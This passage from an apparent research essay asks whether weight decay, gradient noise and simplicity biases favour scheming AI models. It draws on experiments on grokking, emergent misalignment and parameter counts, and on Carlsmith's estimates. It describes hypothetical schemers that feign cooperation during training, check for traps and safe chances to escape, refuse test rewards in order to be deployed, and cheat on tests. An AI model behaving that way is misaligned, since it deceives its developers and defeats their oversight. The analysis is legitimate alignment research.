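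Decay also removed a shortcut left over from earlier in training. Of the 30 one-layer networks trained without decay, 18 judged the new strings by their first bracket, which would have given many wrong answers on the training data. Every one-layer network trained with decay used the counting rule. Without decay, the shortcut apparently survived in a part of the network that no longer affected training performance, as we would expect if decay removes parts that the data no longer support.

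### How a choice between goals differs

Two goals could differ much less in the squared norm they require than memorising and generalising do. Suppose two models share machinery with a squared norm of 10,000, and the parts specific to their goals add 10 and 10.1. Their total squared norms then differ by 0.001%, whereas the solutions in grokking differed by a factor of at least 7.5.

In grokking, the gap in weight norm between the memorising and generalising circuits also grows with the data, because a memorising circuit needs larger weights to fit each new example. A fixed goal does not obviously need larger weights as the data grows. Some goals might, if new training tasks keep adding exceptions to them, but more examples of behaviour that both goals already produce would not increase the weight norm either goal needs.

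There is still a case for expecting decay to decide between goals. If two goals lead to identical behaviour in training, the loss never opposes a move from one to the other, so even a slight pressure could prevail in time. A simple calculation shows how much time it would need. Suppose that each goal-specific part has two layers and produces an output of c r², where r is its weight norm and c its efficiency. If the data push the output up with force F, then under ordinary gradient descent

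$$\frac{dr}{dt} = (2cF - \gamma)\,r$$

The more efficient part, with efficiency c₁, settles when 2c₁F = γ. The other part then shrinks at the rate

$$\gamma\left(1 - \frac{c_2}{c_1}\right)$$

In the earlier example of 100,000 steps at a constant learning rate, an unused weight shrank at the rate γ and kept about 5% of its size. In the same run, decay would nearly remove a part with a tenth of its rival's efficiency, leaving about 7% of its size, while a part with 99% of its rival's efficiency would keep 97%.

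Over a run of that length, decay would hardly change the balance between two nearly equal goals, and whichever was stronger early on would probably stay stronger. AdamW would change the exact rates. The calculation also assumes that both parts can coexist and that training can shift smoothly between them, which may be false for goals.

### What an experiment on goals would need

A direct test could train an agent in mazes where a key and a box always occupy the same square. An agent that seeks the key would earn the same reward as one that seeks the box. In the test mazes, the two objects would be in different places.

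The two policies have to earn exactly the same training reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) considers training in which situations that separate the intended goal from a substitute are rare but present. Even a few such situations would let the reward influence the choice, as with the CoinRun agents that saw a randomly placed coin in 2% of levels. Experimenters could start with none and gradually add more to find out how many are needed to outweigh the effect of weight decay.

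The two groups of agents would also have to be equally capable. If the box-seeking agents navigated better, weight decay might be selecting their navigation method rather than their goal. One check is to reward each agent briefly for reaching the other object and see whether both learn equally fast and then perform equally well.

To measure the weight norm each goal requires, experimenters could first train one group of agents in mazes that reward only the key and another in mazes that reward only the box. They would then train both groups in the ambiguous mazes until the norms settled, and compare the norms of agents with the same training loss, because more confident outputs usually take larger weights. If agents with the goal that requires a larger norm switched to the other goal during this stage, that would be a close counterpart of ungrokking. If both groups kept their goals, the order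 of learning would matter more than the norm.

Neuron counts would be a poor substitute for the norm. In Sager and colleagues' experiments, two training methods produced the same algorithm for modular addition at nearly the same norm, but one spread it over about 154 of 256 neurons and the other over about 254. A difference in neuron count could therefore come from the optimiser rather than the goal.

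The main experiment would train networks from random weights at different strengths of weight decay, from zero to the point where performance drops. Runs with weak decay would need more steps, because each step shrinks the weights less. Experimenters would also have to prevent the rounding errors that Prieto and colleagues found. Otherwise, decay might change the outcome merely by keeping learning going.

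A second version of the maze could reverse which solution needs the larger weight norm. If the key can be recognised only by a complicated pattern, seeking it should require a larger norm, although the rewards stay the same. If the preference is due to norm, it should then flip, just as the preference for the general rule flips at the critical dataset size.

The sweep would need many runs. Li and colleagues trained 15 networks at each combination of settings and found that varying only the starting weights or the order of the data could change accuracy on the new strings by more than 90 percentage points. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of agents that seek the key would take about 390 runs at each strength of decay, by the usual statistical standards.

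Finally, in at least one version, the goal with the shorter description should have the larger weight norm. If stronger decay then made the other goal more common, decay would be selecting for small weights rather than short descriptions, and it would not support the simplicity argument's claim that training favours goals that are short to describe.

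## Separating weight decay and noise from other causes of what is learned

Networks can favour simple functions before weight decay or gradient noise has any effect, because random weights produce any given simple function far more often than any given complex one. What a network learns in training also depends on the order in which it learns things, the concepts it already has and the reward it receives. To measure the effect of weight decay or noise, researchers have to vary it and keep these other causes fixed. Most experiments on which rule a network learns when several fit the same data varied something else.

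### Simple functions from random weights

The parameter-function map takes each setting of a network's weights to the function the network computes. Many settings give the same function, so random weights produce some functions more often than others. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured this in a small ReLU network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 neurons each, and one binary output. There are 128 possible combinations of inputs, and so 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions.

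They sampled as many as ten billion settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared. If all functions were equally likely, almost certainly none would have appeared twice. Instead, the r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(89r), so the most common one had a probability of about 1%. To measure complexity, they wrote a function's 128 outputs in a row and applied a Lempel–Ziv measure, which gives low values to strings with repeated patterns, much as a file-compression program makes such strings shorter. All the common functions had low complexity, and changing the distribution of the weights made little difference.

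These networks were untrained, so neither weight decay nor gradient noise can explain why they computed simple functions. Collapse, in which neurons merge or vanish, can't explain it either, because two neurons with randomly drawn weights are almost never identical and their weights are almost never zero.

This early work could not show that the bias makes trained networks generalise, because the researchers had no way to change it much. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) weakened the bias by giving a ten-layer tanh network larger initial weights. They trained networks with small and large initial weights on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks got all 64 right, then tested them on the other 64. When the target function was simple, the networks with large initial weights made many more errors. When it was very complex, both kinds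 did badly. The experiment varied the size of the initial weights, not weight decay or noise, so it is evidence for a simplicity bias but not for collapse.

A fairly modest change in the bias had a large effect because complex functions are so numerous. The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2ᴷ. With small initial weights, the probability of each one falls roughly as 2⁻ᴷ, so the two roughly cancel. There are about a million times as many functions at 40 bits as at 20, but each is about a million times less likely. With large initial weights, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, yet random weights mostly gave complex ones. Even a huge advantage for each simple function may therefore not make simple functions likely as a group.

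### The dispute over the Levin bound

Valle Pérez and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to expect the bias, based on a relative of the Levin bound. If P(f) is the probability that random weights give the function f, and K̃(f) is an estimate of the function's complexity, then

$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde K(f) + b}$$

where a and b depend on the map but not on f.

In online discussions of this work, one critic called the bound close to trivial. It implies that every likely function is simple, but not the converse, and it would hold even for a network that could compute only linear functions. Another critic objected, much as Carlsmith does, that the reasoning seems to apply to any learning algorithm. The original Levin bound assumes finitely many possible weight settings, so it does not apply directly to ordinary networks.

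One of the researchers involved replied that the argument has content because it requires that many settings of the weights give the same function, that the map is much simpler than the most complex functions, and that the map already favours some functions. The researcher accepted that the bound does not describe a mechanism and applies equally to architectures with clearly different biases. Valle Pérez and colleagues had themselves written that such arguments prove what form a map's bias takes if it exists, but not that it exists.

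The critics are right about the direction of the bound, which matters for scheming. The simplicity argument needs short goals to be likely, but the bound implies only that likely functions are short. For example, a program of a few lines can run for so long that a network would have to be larger than the universe to compute the same result. Random weights would never produce that function, even though its description is short. The experiments do show that some simple functions are common, but only for functions of seven binary inputs, which are very different from goals.

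### Random sampling compared with training

Louis (2024), who worked on both sets of experiments, hypothesises that the parameter-function map is the main source of a network's bias and that the optimiser has only second-order effects. If so, weight decay and gradient noise would make little difference to which function a network learns. Mingard and colleagues found that networks trained with SGD learned functions about as complex as random sampling would predict. But they also think that much of the recent progress in large models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the optimiser adds.

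One can test the hypothesis by comparing trained networks with random ones that fit the same data. Random guessing almost never finds such networks, so Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, estimated how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy, using a random walk biased towards rarely visited combinations. Their networks classified images of digits or clothing into ten classes, and every weight was either +1 or −1. All networks of the same design therefore had the same weight norm, so a preference for a smaller norm could not have favoured one finished network over another.

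The table gives test accuracy averaged over three network designs and two sets of images. "Random" refers to the most common accuracy among all the networks that got every training image right.

| Training images | Random | Trained on all images at once | Trained on small batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 31% | 58% | 54% |
| 300 | 65% | 79% | 75% |
| 600 | 71% | 82% | 79% |

Trained networks were nearly twice as accurate as a typical random solution with 30 images, but only about 10 percentage points more accurate with 600. The map therefore explains more of the outcome as the data increase, at least in networks this small, though training still improves accuracy.

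Gradient noise did not produce that addition. Training on all the images at once, which has no batch noise, gave the higher average accuracy in 16 of the 18 comparisons, though the spread between runs was often larger than the difference.

Another experiment points the other way. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) reports that networks trained with batches of 32 were 2.25 percentage points more accurate on new data than networks trained with batches of 2,048, although all of them fitted the training data perfectly. Smaller batches helped even when the experimenters scaled the learning rate in proportion to the batch size. According to the theory of collapse, that scaling should leave the noise threshold roughly unchanged, so the gain may not come from noise deleting weak parts of the network. Both experiments varied batch noise and measured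 accuracy. Connecting the results to collapse would also require counting the merged and vanished neurons.

### Activation functions

The bias also depends on the shape of the activation function. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) defined this shape with about 50 adjustable points. They tuned the points so that networks trained from scratch would do well on new data, then compared these networks with ordinary ReLU networks. They measured a network's complexity by how much its output goes up and down along a straight line between two training examples.

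Tuning the activation function improved image classification little, and tuning that started from ReLU ended near GELU, which many networks already use. It helped more on other tasks. On 16 sets of tabular data, tuned functions closed the gap between neural networks and decision trees. They also helped when a network had to output a digit's value as a number instead of choosing a class. In these cases, the better networks generally computed more complex functions. On modular addition, networks with a tuned function learned about ten times faster than ReLU networks, and grokking essentially disappeared.

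They also trained networks on pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph, where either half was enough to predict the label. ReLU networks relied entirely on the digit and did no better than guessing when only the photograph was informative. Networks with an activation function tuned for photographs used the photograph more, but after long enough training they went back to relying mainly on the digit.

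Only the activation function differed between these networks, so the result counts against treating a preference for simplicity as a fixed property of training, but it is not evidence about weight decay or noise. Anyone applying the simplicity premise to a future AI system would need to know how strong the bias is in that system's architecture.

### Cues learned early

A network may also prefer one cue to another because it learns that cue sooner. Suppose that two cues predict the right answer equally well and that each acts through its own pair of weights:

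$$\text{output} = a_1 u_1 w_1 + a_2 u_2 w_2$$

The numbers a₁ and a₂ are the strengths of the cues in the input, and the output should be 1. If the two weights in each pair start out equal, then under gradient descent without decay or noise each product p = uw follows

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = 2a_i\,(1 - \text{output})\,p_i$$

Both products stop growing once the output reaches 1, whichever cue produced it. If the first cue is twice as strong as the second and both products start at 0.001, the first cue supplies 98% of the output by the time the error is gone. The second product has grown only 22-fold, because learning the first cue removed the error from which the network would have learned the second.

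Neither rule is obviously simpler, since both have the same form and the same number of weights. Weight decay would also favour the stronger cue, because that cue needs smaller weights to produce the same output. So if a trained network relies on the stronger cue, researchers can't tell whether decay or speed of learning was responsible. They could find out by training without decay and checking whether the preference remains.

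If the cues are equally strong, the two products keep their initial ratio. Products that start at 0.01 and 0.001 end at about 0.91 and 0.09, so which cue matters more depends on the random initial weights, a small case of path dependence.

Path dependence competes with compression as an explanation of what networks learn. If compression alone determined the outcome, two runs with the same weight decay should end with the same rule, whatever order they learned things in. If the path matters, a network may keep a rule just because it learned that rule first and the rule left no error for training to correct. Hubinger's argument for schemers under high path dependence relies on this mechanism and does not need the simplicity premise.

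Reinforcement learning adds another source of path dependence. Training strengthens actions that earn reward, but a model can earn reward only for actions it tries. The AI safety researchers Mallen and Shlegeris give the example of a model that tries to cheat early in training and receives a few penalties. It may then stop trying that kind of cheating and never discover a subtler version that would have earned more reward.

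### The behavioural selection model

Reward can also decide directly between goals. In December 2025, Mallen and Shlegeris set out the behavioural selection model, which treats an AI system as a collection of "cognitive patterns", computations that influence what it does. Training strengthens a pattern if the resulting actions earn reward. To predict which patterns will end up in control, they draw a causal diagram in which actions lead to reward, reward leads to influence over the system's behaviour in deployment, and that influence leads to long-term results.

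In the simplest version of this diagram, three kinds of motive earn the most reward possible. A reward-seeker wants the reward itself or something very close to it. A schemer seeks reward only as a means to its long-term goal. A mixture of narrow motives can earn as much if each covers part of training. For example, a model might care about passing tests when it writes code and about sounding agreeable in conversation.

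A model with the goal that developers intend may get less reward than a model with a different goal. For example, if some of the tests in a coding task are wrong, a model whose goal is to write correct code will score lower than one whose goal is to pass the tests. The reward then discourages the intended goal, however simple it is.

When several motives earn equal reward, which one a model learns depends on what Mallen and Shlegeris call an implicit prior, a catch-all for influences other than selection by behaviour. Simplicity may favour reward-seekers and schemers, because one general motive could take fewer parameters than many narrow ones. The counting argument favours schemers. Speed favours narrow motives, because they need less reasoning and a transformer's depth limits how many steps fit into one pass. Pretraining also matters, because a language model starts with concepts and habits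 learned from human text, and current models keep many of these even when other behaviour would earn more reward.

Another item on their list resembles the effect of weight decay. During training, a schemer may never need to do anything except seek reward, so the parts that would make it behave differently later could gradually disappear, leaving a reward-seeker. Weight decay could cause this, and so work against schemers, if those parts were unused. But if the model keeps reasoning from its long-term goal to its decision to cooperate, the weights behind that reasoning are in use, and the data may maintain them.

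Developers also select among models by testing them before release, for example by offering a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker would accept and reveal its motive, but a schemer might refuse in order to be deployed. If developers then retrain or discard the models that accept, they may favour schemers for reasons unrelated to simplicity.

A commenter objected that the model leaves out reflection, meaning an AI system's own reasoning about what it should want, and expected reflection to be one of the main influences on powerful systems. The 2026 follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, accepts that reflection may even be the dominant cause of such systems' motives. It adds that motives may keep changing in deployment as systems share memories and ideas, much as human motives depend on culture as well as evolution. If so, any preference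 for simple goals during training may have less effect on what a system eventually wants.

Mallen and Shlegeris's behavioural selection model is a way of organising hypotheses, and they do not measure how much each part of the prior contributes. Weight decay and noise could be part of that prior, but the model gives no reason to think they dominate it.

### Colour against shape

Hubinger's classifier, which sorted images by colour when shape would have worked as well, is a common example of a preference for simple rules. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain such preferences by description length. They suppose that a network learns the rule with the smallest total cost,

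$$L(\text{rule}) + N \cdot D(\text{rule})$$

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples and D is the number of extra bits per example that the rule's imperfect predictions cost.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a colour rule takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.3 extra bits per example, while a shape rule takes 1,000 bits and needs 0.1. The totals are equal at 4,500 examples. With fewer examples the colour rule has the smaller total, and with more the shape rule does.

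Marty and colleagues tested this with coloured images of handwritten digits. Networks had to say whether the digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digit's shape determined the answer, apart from some random errors, and its colour was usually a less reliable guide. The researchers could also add a small watermark that could predict the label very well, but only for a network that memorised many arbitrary patterns. As the amount of data grew, networks changed which cue they used, as the formula predicts. More data can therefore help by moving a network from colour to shape, and later do harm by moving it from shape to a watermark that is unreliable on other data.

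The formula is a good argument for the simplicity premise. If two rules predict the training data equally well, D is the same for both, and the rule with the shorter description is favoured regardless of the amount of data. But L depends on the learner. Marty and colleagues estimate it with prequential coding, which adds up a network's prediction errors as it learns from successive batches of examples. A rule therefore counts as simple if this kind of network learns it from few examples. By that standard, the stronger of two otherwise identical cues could count as simpler.

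Their experiment varies the amount of data and the reliability and complexity of the cues. Changing any of these could alter which rule the model learns even with weight decay and gradient noise held fixed, so the experiment cannot be evidence about collapse.

### The history of the CoinRun agent

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of CoinRun training levels, agents ran past it far less often. One commenter on the counting argument took this as a sign that training favours simple rules. An agent could have learned a strange rule that reaches the coin in those few levels and does something else everywhere else. Such rules vastly outnumber sensible ones, but the agents mostly learned to go for the coin. This is reasonable evidence for some bias towards rules that generalise. It also shows that reward can separate two goals with few examples once the goals lead to different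 scores.

An agent trained on CoinRun may learn to run right because that rule needs smaller weights, because it learns the rule earlier, or because its architecture makes direction easier to represent than the coin. Changing the coin's position doesn't separate these explanations, so the result can't count as evidence about collapse, although researchers often cite CoinRun when they discuss simple goals.

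### Misalignment after narrow fine-tuning

Language models provide a case closer to scheming. If developers fine-tune a safe model on a narrow set of harmful answers, such as code with hidden security flaws or bad financial advice, it may also start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The training data fit both a narrow rule, such as "give bad financial advice", and a broad one, such as "give bad advice about everything".

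Soligo and colleagues found that training reaches the broad solution much more easily than the narrow one. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) cite this work in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* and tried to get a narrower result by changing the learning-rate schedule. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, with learning rates that fell smoothly, restarted, or rose and fell in cycles.

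None of the schedules made a meaningful difference. The team looked for pairs of runs in which one run both fitted the training data better and was better aligned on other questions. The largest alignment advantage in such a pair was about 2 points on a 100-point scale when they tested 320 questions about harmful topics. It was as high as 19 points with 24 questions, which suggests that the larger differences were mostly chance.

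The schedules changed the learning rate and therefore also the effect of gradient noise. The result is weak evidence that noise did not determine whether misalignment was broad or narrow here. It is almost no evidence about weight decay. The runs with smoothly falling rates lasted about 300 steps at a learning rate of at most 0.00003, so even with a decay coefficient of 0.1, an unused weight would lose less than 0.1% of its size.

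Concepts from earlier training had a clearer influence. Before fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues recorded the model's activations on the test questions. From these they could predict 20 to 50% of the variation between questions in how well aligned the model's answers were after fine-tuning. If the activations for a test question were similar to those for the training questions beforehand, fine-tuning also changed both in much the same way. The fine-tuning data still mattered, because different harmful data sets affected different questions.

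Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested whether the order of training matters. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first the model seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples and to stay aligned when the risky advice returned. This looked like strong path dependence, as though the brief safe training had made the model resistant to risky advice.

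But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again. Much of the apparent effect of training order had come from this superficial difference in length.

In one of their runs, the weights that fine-tuning changed turned sharply in a new direction during the first phase but not in the later ones, so such turns did not reliably accompany changes in behaviour. A sudden change in the weights is therefore weak evidence that a model's motives have changed.

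Both teams used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains only a pair of small matrices for each weight matrix it modifies. The product of the two small matrices has low rank by design (rank 1 in some of Rao and colleagues' runs), so low rank in these updates is not a sign of collapse. Rao and colleagues also kept the batch size at 2 throughout and varied the data order and answer length but not the strength of weight decay, so their results are not evidence about collapse either.

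## Estimating how much simplicity separates one goal from another

No experiment has isolated the effect of weight decay or gradient noise on a model's goal, so we can only estimate the size of a schemer's simplicity advantage. Carlsmith estimates in one calculation that a schemer saves at most about a millionth of a large model's parameters, and in another that it saves about 50 parameters out of a trillion. Whether savings this small matter depends on how training selects between models.

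### The cost of a concept

Carlsmith notes that GPT-4 seemed to grasp a great many human concepts with roughly a trillion parameters. He assumes that at most 1% of those parameters represent concepts as complex as honesty, and that the model has at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then uses at most a million parameters on average. A schemer whose goal needed only one parameter would use 999,999 fewer parameters than a model whose goal contained the whole concept of honesty. He considers this estimate generous, since a large dictionary has about 500,000 words, and with that many concepts the average would be 20,000 parameters.

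But a schemer can't save these parameters. To appear honest, it has to know what honesty is, and to seek reward, it has to know what its developers reward. Every candidate model therefore has to represent these concepts, so the relevant difference in simplicity is how many extra parameters it takes to make one of them a goal.

Weight decay tends to merge or remove redundant neurons, at least within a layer. If an aligned model had two copies of the concept of honesty, one in its world model and one in its goal, weight decay would push it towards a single copy that served both purposes. This collapse would reduce the disadvantage of a complicated goal.

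The developers' goal may itself be simple. Carlsmith notes that they might train a model just to collect gold coins within each episode. He also cites later work in which Hubinger and others say that predicting the next token is about as simple as the simplest long-term goals. In such cases, a schemer's goal would be little simpler than the one the developers intended.

### The cost of a pointer

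Once a model has learned a concept, its goal could be a pointer, an instruction to pursue whatever a certain part of its world model represents. Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may be harder to learn, but it isn't clear that someone who knows both concepts needs more machinery to pursue wabi-sabi than to pursue pleasure.

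To estimate the most parameters a schemer could save, he imagines a model with 2⁵⁰ concepts, or about 10¹⁵. Fifty bits are enough to give each concept its own label, so an efficient set of labels needs at most 50 bits per label on average. If the developers' goal has a label of average length, the schemer's goal has a label of almost no bits, and each parameter stores one bit, the schemer saves at most 50 parameters.

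One bit per parameter is probably too low an estimate. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained transformers on random data until the models could memorise no more, and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits from similar work. At 3.6 bits, a 50-bit pointer would fit into 14 parameters, though a real network may not store its pointers that efficiently.

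By the same measurement, a trillion parameters would hold about 3.6 trillion bits. That is far too few to store 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) concepts separately, so most of them would have to be combinations of simpler ones. A pointer to one of 500,000 dictionary words needs only 19 bits. Carlsmith remarks that the precise number of concepts doesn't matter much, which is true of capacity, since 19 and 50 parameters are both negligible. But the number does matter if each bit halves a goal's probability.

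There is some experimental evidence that a very small change can redirect what a model already knows. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) froze a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained just 13 numbers, using fixed random matrices to turn them into changes throughout the network. Training these numbers with reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 76% to 91%. The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. Across six mathematics benchmarks, training 13 numbers achieved about two-thirds of the improvement from training all the weights. Larger models needed smaller updates.

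The model probably already had most of the necessary skill, and its earlier training may have included similar problems. The experiment changed how well the model used that skill and did not test its goals. Still, the result makes it more plausible that a model with the right concepts could acquire an aligned goal through a small change.

### Choosing the cheapest pointer

A defender of the simplicity argument can accept all of this and reply that an aligned model has to point at what its developers want, whereas a schemer can use whichever long-term goal takes the fewest bits to point at. Carlsmith imagines a database in which the developers' goal is at location 12,634, while some goals that would motivate scheming are among the first 100. Writing down 12,634 takes about 14 bits, compared with about 7 for 100. He thinks this is probably the best way to make the argument, although he doubts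 that real networks store concepts in anything like a database.

The reply does not require any goal to have an especially short pointer. Suppose that all 2⁵⁰ pointers take 50 bits and that each bit halves a pointer's probability. The pointer to the developers' goal then has a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. If almost all the others would lead to scheming, their probabilities add up to nearly 1, which is about the probability that a single schemer's goal would have if its pointer took no bits. Counting goals therefore gives the same odds here as comparing their lengths.

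However, an efficient labelling scheme gives the shortest labels to whatever comes up most often, as Morse code does with the letter E. Instructions and rewards come up constantly in training. If the developers' goal accounted for one in every 100 uses of a concept, its label would take about 7 bits, and the odds in favour of schemers would be at most about 100 to 1.

There may also be several ways to point at what the developers want. Hubinger says this in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, where he compares models that use such pointers to people who follow different but equivalent copies of the Bible. A thousand equivalent pointers would together be about as likely as one pointer that was 10 bits shorter. Hubinger still expects schemers to have far more options.

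### Three ways to value 50 bits

Fifty parameters are one 20-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. If simplicity matters only because it frees parameters for other uses, saving 50 of them gives a negligible advantage.

If each extra bit halves the probability of a model, the same 50 bits give odds of about 10¹⁵ to 1, but if it takes ten extra bits to halve the probability, the odds are only 32 to 1. Mingard and colleagues found a rate close to one halving per bit in randomly initialised networks, but they studied functions of seven binary inputs, and nobody has measured the rate for goals.

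A third approach combines this prior with the evidence from training. Suppose that training works like Bayesian updating, in which each model's prior probability is multiplied by the probability it assigns to the data. Then

$$\ln(\text{odds of a schemer}) = \Delta K \ln 2 - n\,\Delta L$$

where ΔK is the number of extra bits in the aligned model's goal, n is the number of training tokens and ΔL is the schemer's extra loss per token. The loss is in nats, units of information based on natural logarithms, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. With 50 bits and 10¹³ tokens, the two terms cancel when

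$$\Delta L = \frac{50 \times 0.693}{10^{13}} \approx 3.5 \times 10^{-12}\ \text{nats per token}$$

This is far too small to measure. Han and colleagues, for example, reported losses to three decimal places.

This calculation is only an illustration, and SGD doesn't carry it out. It assumes that probability halves with each bit, that every token counts once and at full weight, and that the schemer's average disadvantage is the same throughout training. But scheming might begin only near the end. If only the last billion tokens counted, a loss difference of 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ nats per token would cancel 50 bits.

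The table applies all three approaches to gaps of different sizes, with one parameter per bit and 10¹³ tokens.

| Extra bits in the aligned goal | Where the gap comes from | Share of a trillion parameters | Odds if each bit halves the probability | Extra loss per token that cancels the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Location 12,634 instead of 100 | 7 in a trillion | 128 to 1 | 4.9 × 10⁻¹³ nats |
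| 19 | One of 500,000 words | 19 in a trillion | 520,000 to 1 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹² nats |
| 50 | One of 2⁵⁰ concepts | 1 in 20 billion | 10¹⁵ to 1 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹² nats |
| 1,000,000 | A full extra copy of "honesty" | 1 in a million | 10³⁰¹'⁰³⁰ to 1 | 6.9 × 10⁻⁸ nats |

Random differences in loss could outweigh a gap of 50 bits, which is about 35 nats. If two models' losses differed randomly by about 0.00001 nats on each token, the differences over 10¹³ tokens would typically add up to about 32 nats. Equal performance by ordinary standards is therefore not enough for the prior alone to determine which model is favoured, because the two models would have to give exactly the same probabilities throughout training.

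### Where collapse could affect a goal

Weight decay and gradient noise affect the difference between two goals according to how a network implements it, not how many bits it takes to describe. They could remove the difference if it lay along a parameter symmetry, had a weak signal or relied on weights that training leaves unused.

If two goals would lead to different behaviour after training, the networks with those goals compute different functions, so no parameter symmetry turns one network into the other. The weights might still be able to move from one goal to the other without changing the training loss. Weight decay would then favour the goal that needs smaller weights.

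Weight decay need not favour the goal with the shorter description. Suppose a network pursues a concept by taking a weighted sum of the activations that represent it. If the activations have norm a, the smallest weights that produce an output of 1 have norm 1/a. A concept whose activations have norm 5 needs weights with a squared norm of 0.04, while one whose activations have norm 2 needs 0.25. Weight decay would therefore favour the concept that the network represents more strongly, however long its definition. Transformers rescale their activations between layers, which complicates the comparison, but concepts that matter in training seem more likely to benefit than a concept like hydrogen.

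Signal strength gives the simplicity argument more support. Any goal that guides behaviour in every episode has a strong signal, but a complicated goal may include exceptions that rarely apply, whereas a goal such as making paperclips has none. An exception that matters in one example out of 10,000 would disappear under decay of strength 0.001, like the earlier rule about 29 February.

Even so, the likely result is an aligned model that handles some unusual cases badly. A schemer would also have to know about the exception to perform well in those cases, and weight decay would act on that knowledge in the same way. A schemer might instead work out the exception from other facts, but so might an aligned model.

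### Machinery that training never uses

Some of a schemer's machinery may have no use until training is over. For example, a neuron might become active only when the model detects a safe chance to escape, and its outgoing weights might switch the model to a new plan. If the neuron never becomes active in training, those weights receive no gradient. In the earlier example of 100,000 steps at a constant learning rate, weight decay would shrink them to 5% of their original size.

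This counts against schemers, since models that never intend to defect don't need the switch.

The effect would be weak if the switch formed late. A model may not understand its situation well enough to scheme until most of its training steps are over, which would leave fewer steps to remove the switch. In the 13-parameter experiment, Morris and colleagues tried learning rates between 0.0000001 and 0.0002. With a rate of 0.000001 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, weight decay would shrink an unused weight by only 0.1% over 10,000 steps.

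A schemer may also have no separate mechanism that triggers defection. If in every episode it computes which action would lead to the most paperclips in the long run, the same weights lead it to cooperate in training and perhaps to escape later. Weight decay then can't remove the ability to defect without also disrupting the reasoning that makes the model perform well.

The model might eventually learn to cooperate out of habit, without reasoning from its long-term goal. Carlsmith suggests that SGD could keep the conclusion "do well in training" and remove the goal that led to it. Once the goal had no effect on the output, the weights encoding it would start to decay. But habits work best on familiar tasks. If new kinds of task kept appearing and the model still had to reason from its goal to handle them, the goal would stay in use.

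### The cost of scheming

Carlsmith divides a schemer's extra reasoning into deciding to perform well, checking for chances to escape and, optionally, undermining its developers in the meantime. He expects the decision to be fairly easy for a capable model. Checking may be harder, because developers can set traps. He compares it to choosing when to steal in a surveillance state whose police keep trying to trick people into stealing. A schemer can give its developers time to improve their defences by being too cautious, or leave itself less capacity for its task by checking too much.

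To compare this extra computation with the simplicity advantage, he imagines a network with 1,000 layers that can perform at most 10,000 steps in sequence on each input. If the decision alone takes ten steps, it uses 0.1% of the available steps. A full extra copy of the concept of honesty would use 0.0001% of the parameters, which is a share 1,000 times smaller. A 50-parameter pointer would use a share 20 million times smaller than the decision's 0.1%.

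These percentages measure different resources, and nobody knows how much each matters in training. A schemer might also do the extra reasoning in parallel with its task, or remember its decision instead of repeating it. But for the pointer to matter more than the extra reasoning, training would have to favour saving parameters far more strongly than saving computation, and Carlsmith sees no reason to expect that. He guesses that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning outweighs the advantage of the simpler goal.

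The Bayesian calculation supports this guess. Suppose the extra reasoning raised the loss by a millionth of a nat per token over the last billion tokens. The total would be 1,000 nats, or about 1,440 bits, far more than 50. Anyone who applies a prior strictly enough to turn 50 bits into enormous odds also has to count small increases in loss strictly.

More tentatively, Carlsmith suggests that a schemer may lack something like a passion for its work. He imagines two equally able people who stack bricks for a million years, one because he loves it and the other for a payment that will let him make paperclips. He would bet on the first to be the better stacker, because that person's tastes and habits all concern bricks. It is unclear whether this carries over to AI systems.

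These differences could all be too small to matter. The outcome may depend more on when developers stop training, or on how much space a model has to write out its reasoning. In that case, neither the simplicity of a schemer's goal nor the computation its reasoning requires would help us much in predicting which model training produces.

### The order in which a model learns

One can also argue that the probability of scheming is below 1%, based on the order in which a model acquires the properties scheming requires. A schemer has to pursue goals, care about the distant future, understand what its developers want and know that it is in training. Caring about the distant future and knowing about training lead to scheming only in combination, because together they give the model a reason to perform well.

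If scheming improves performance in proportion to gs, where g is the strength of the model's long-term goals and s is its understanding of its situation, then the slope with respect to g is proportional to s, and the slope with respect to s is proportional to g. When g and s are both zero, both slopes are zero, so gradient descent gets no push from this benefit to increase either. This resembles the earlier model of a weight that is the product of two factors, where zero is a saddle point and weight decay can stop a weak product from growing.

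The weak point is the assumption that both start near zero. A model may learn about its situation because the facts help it predict text or complete tasks. Carlsmith thinks a capable model could be close to understanding its situation after pretraining alone. Once s is above zero, the gradient can favour larger values of g.

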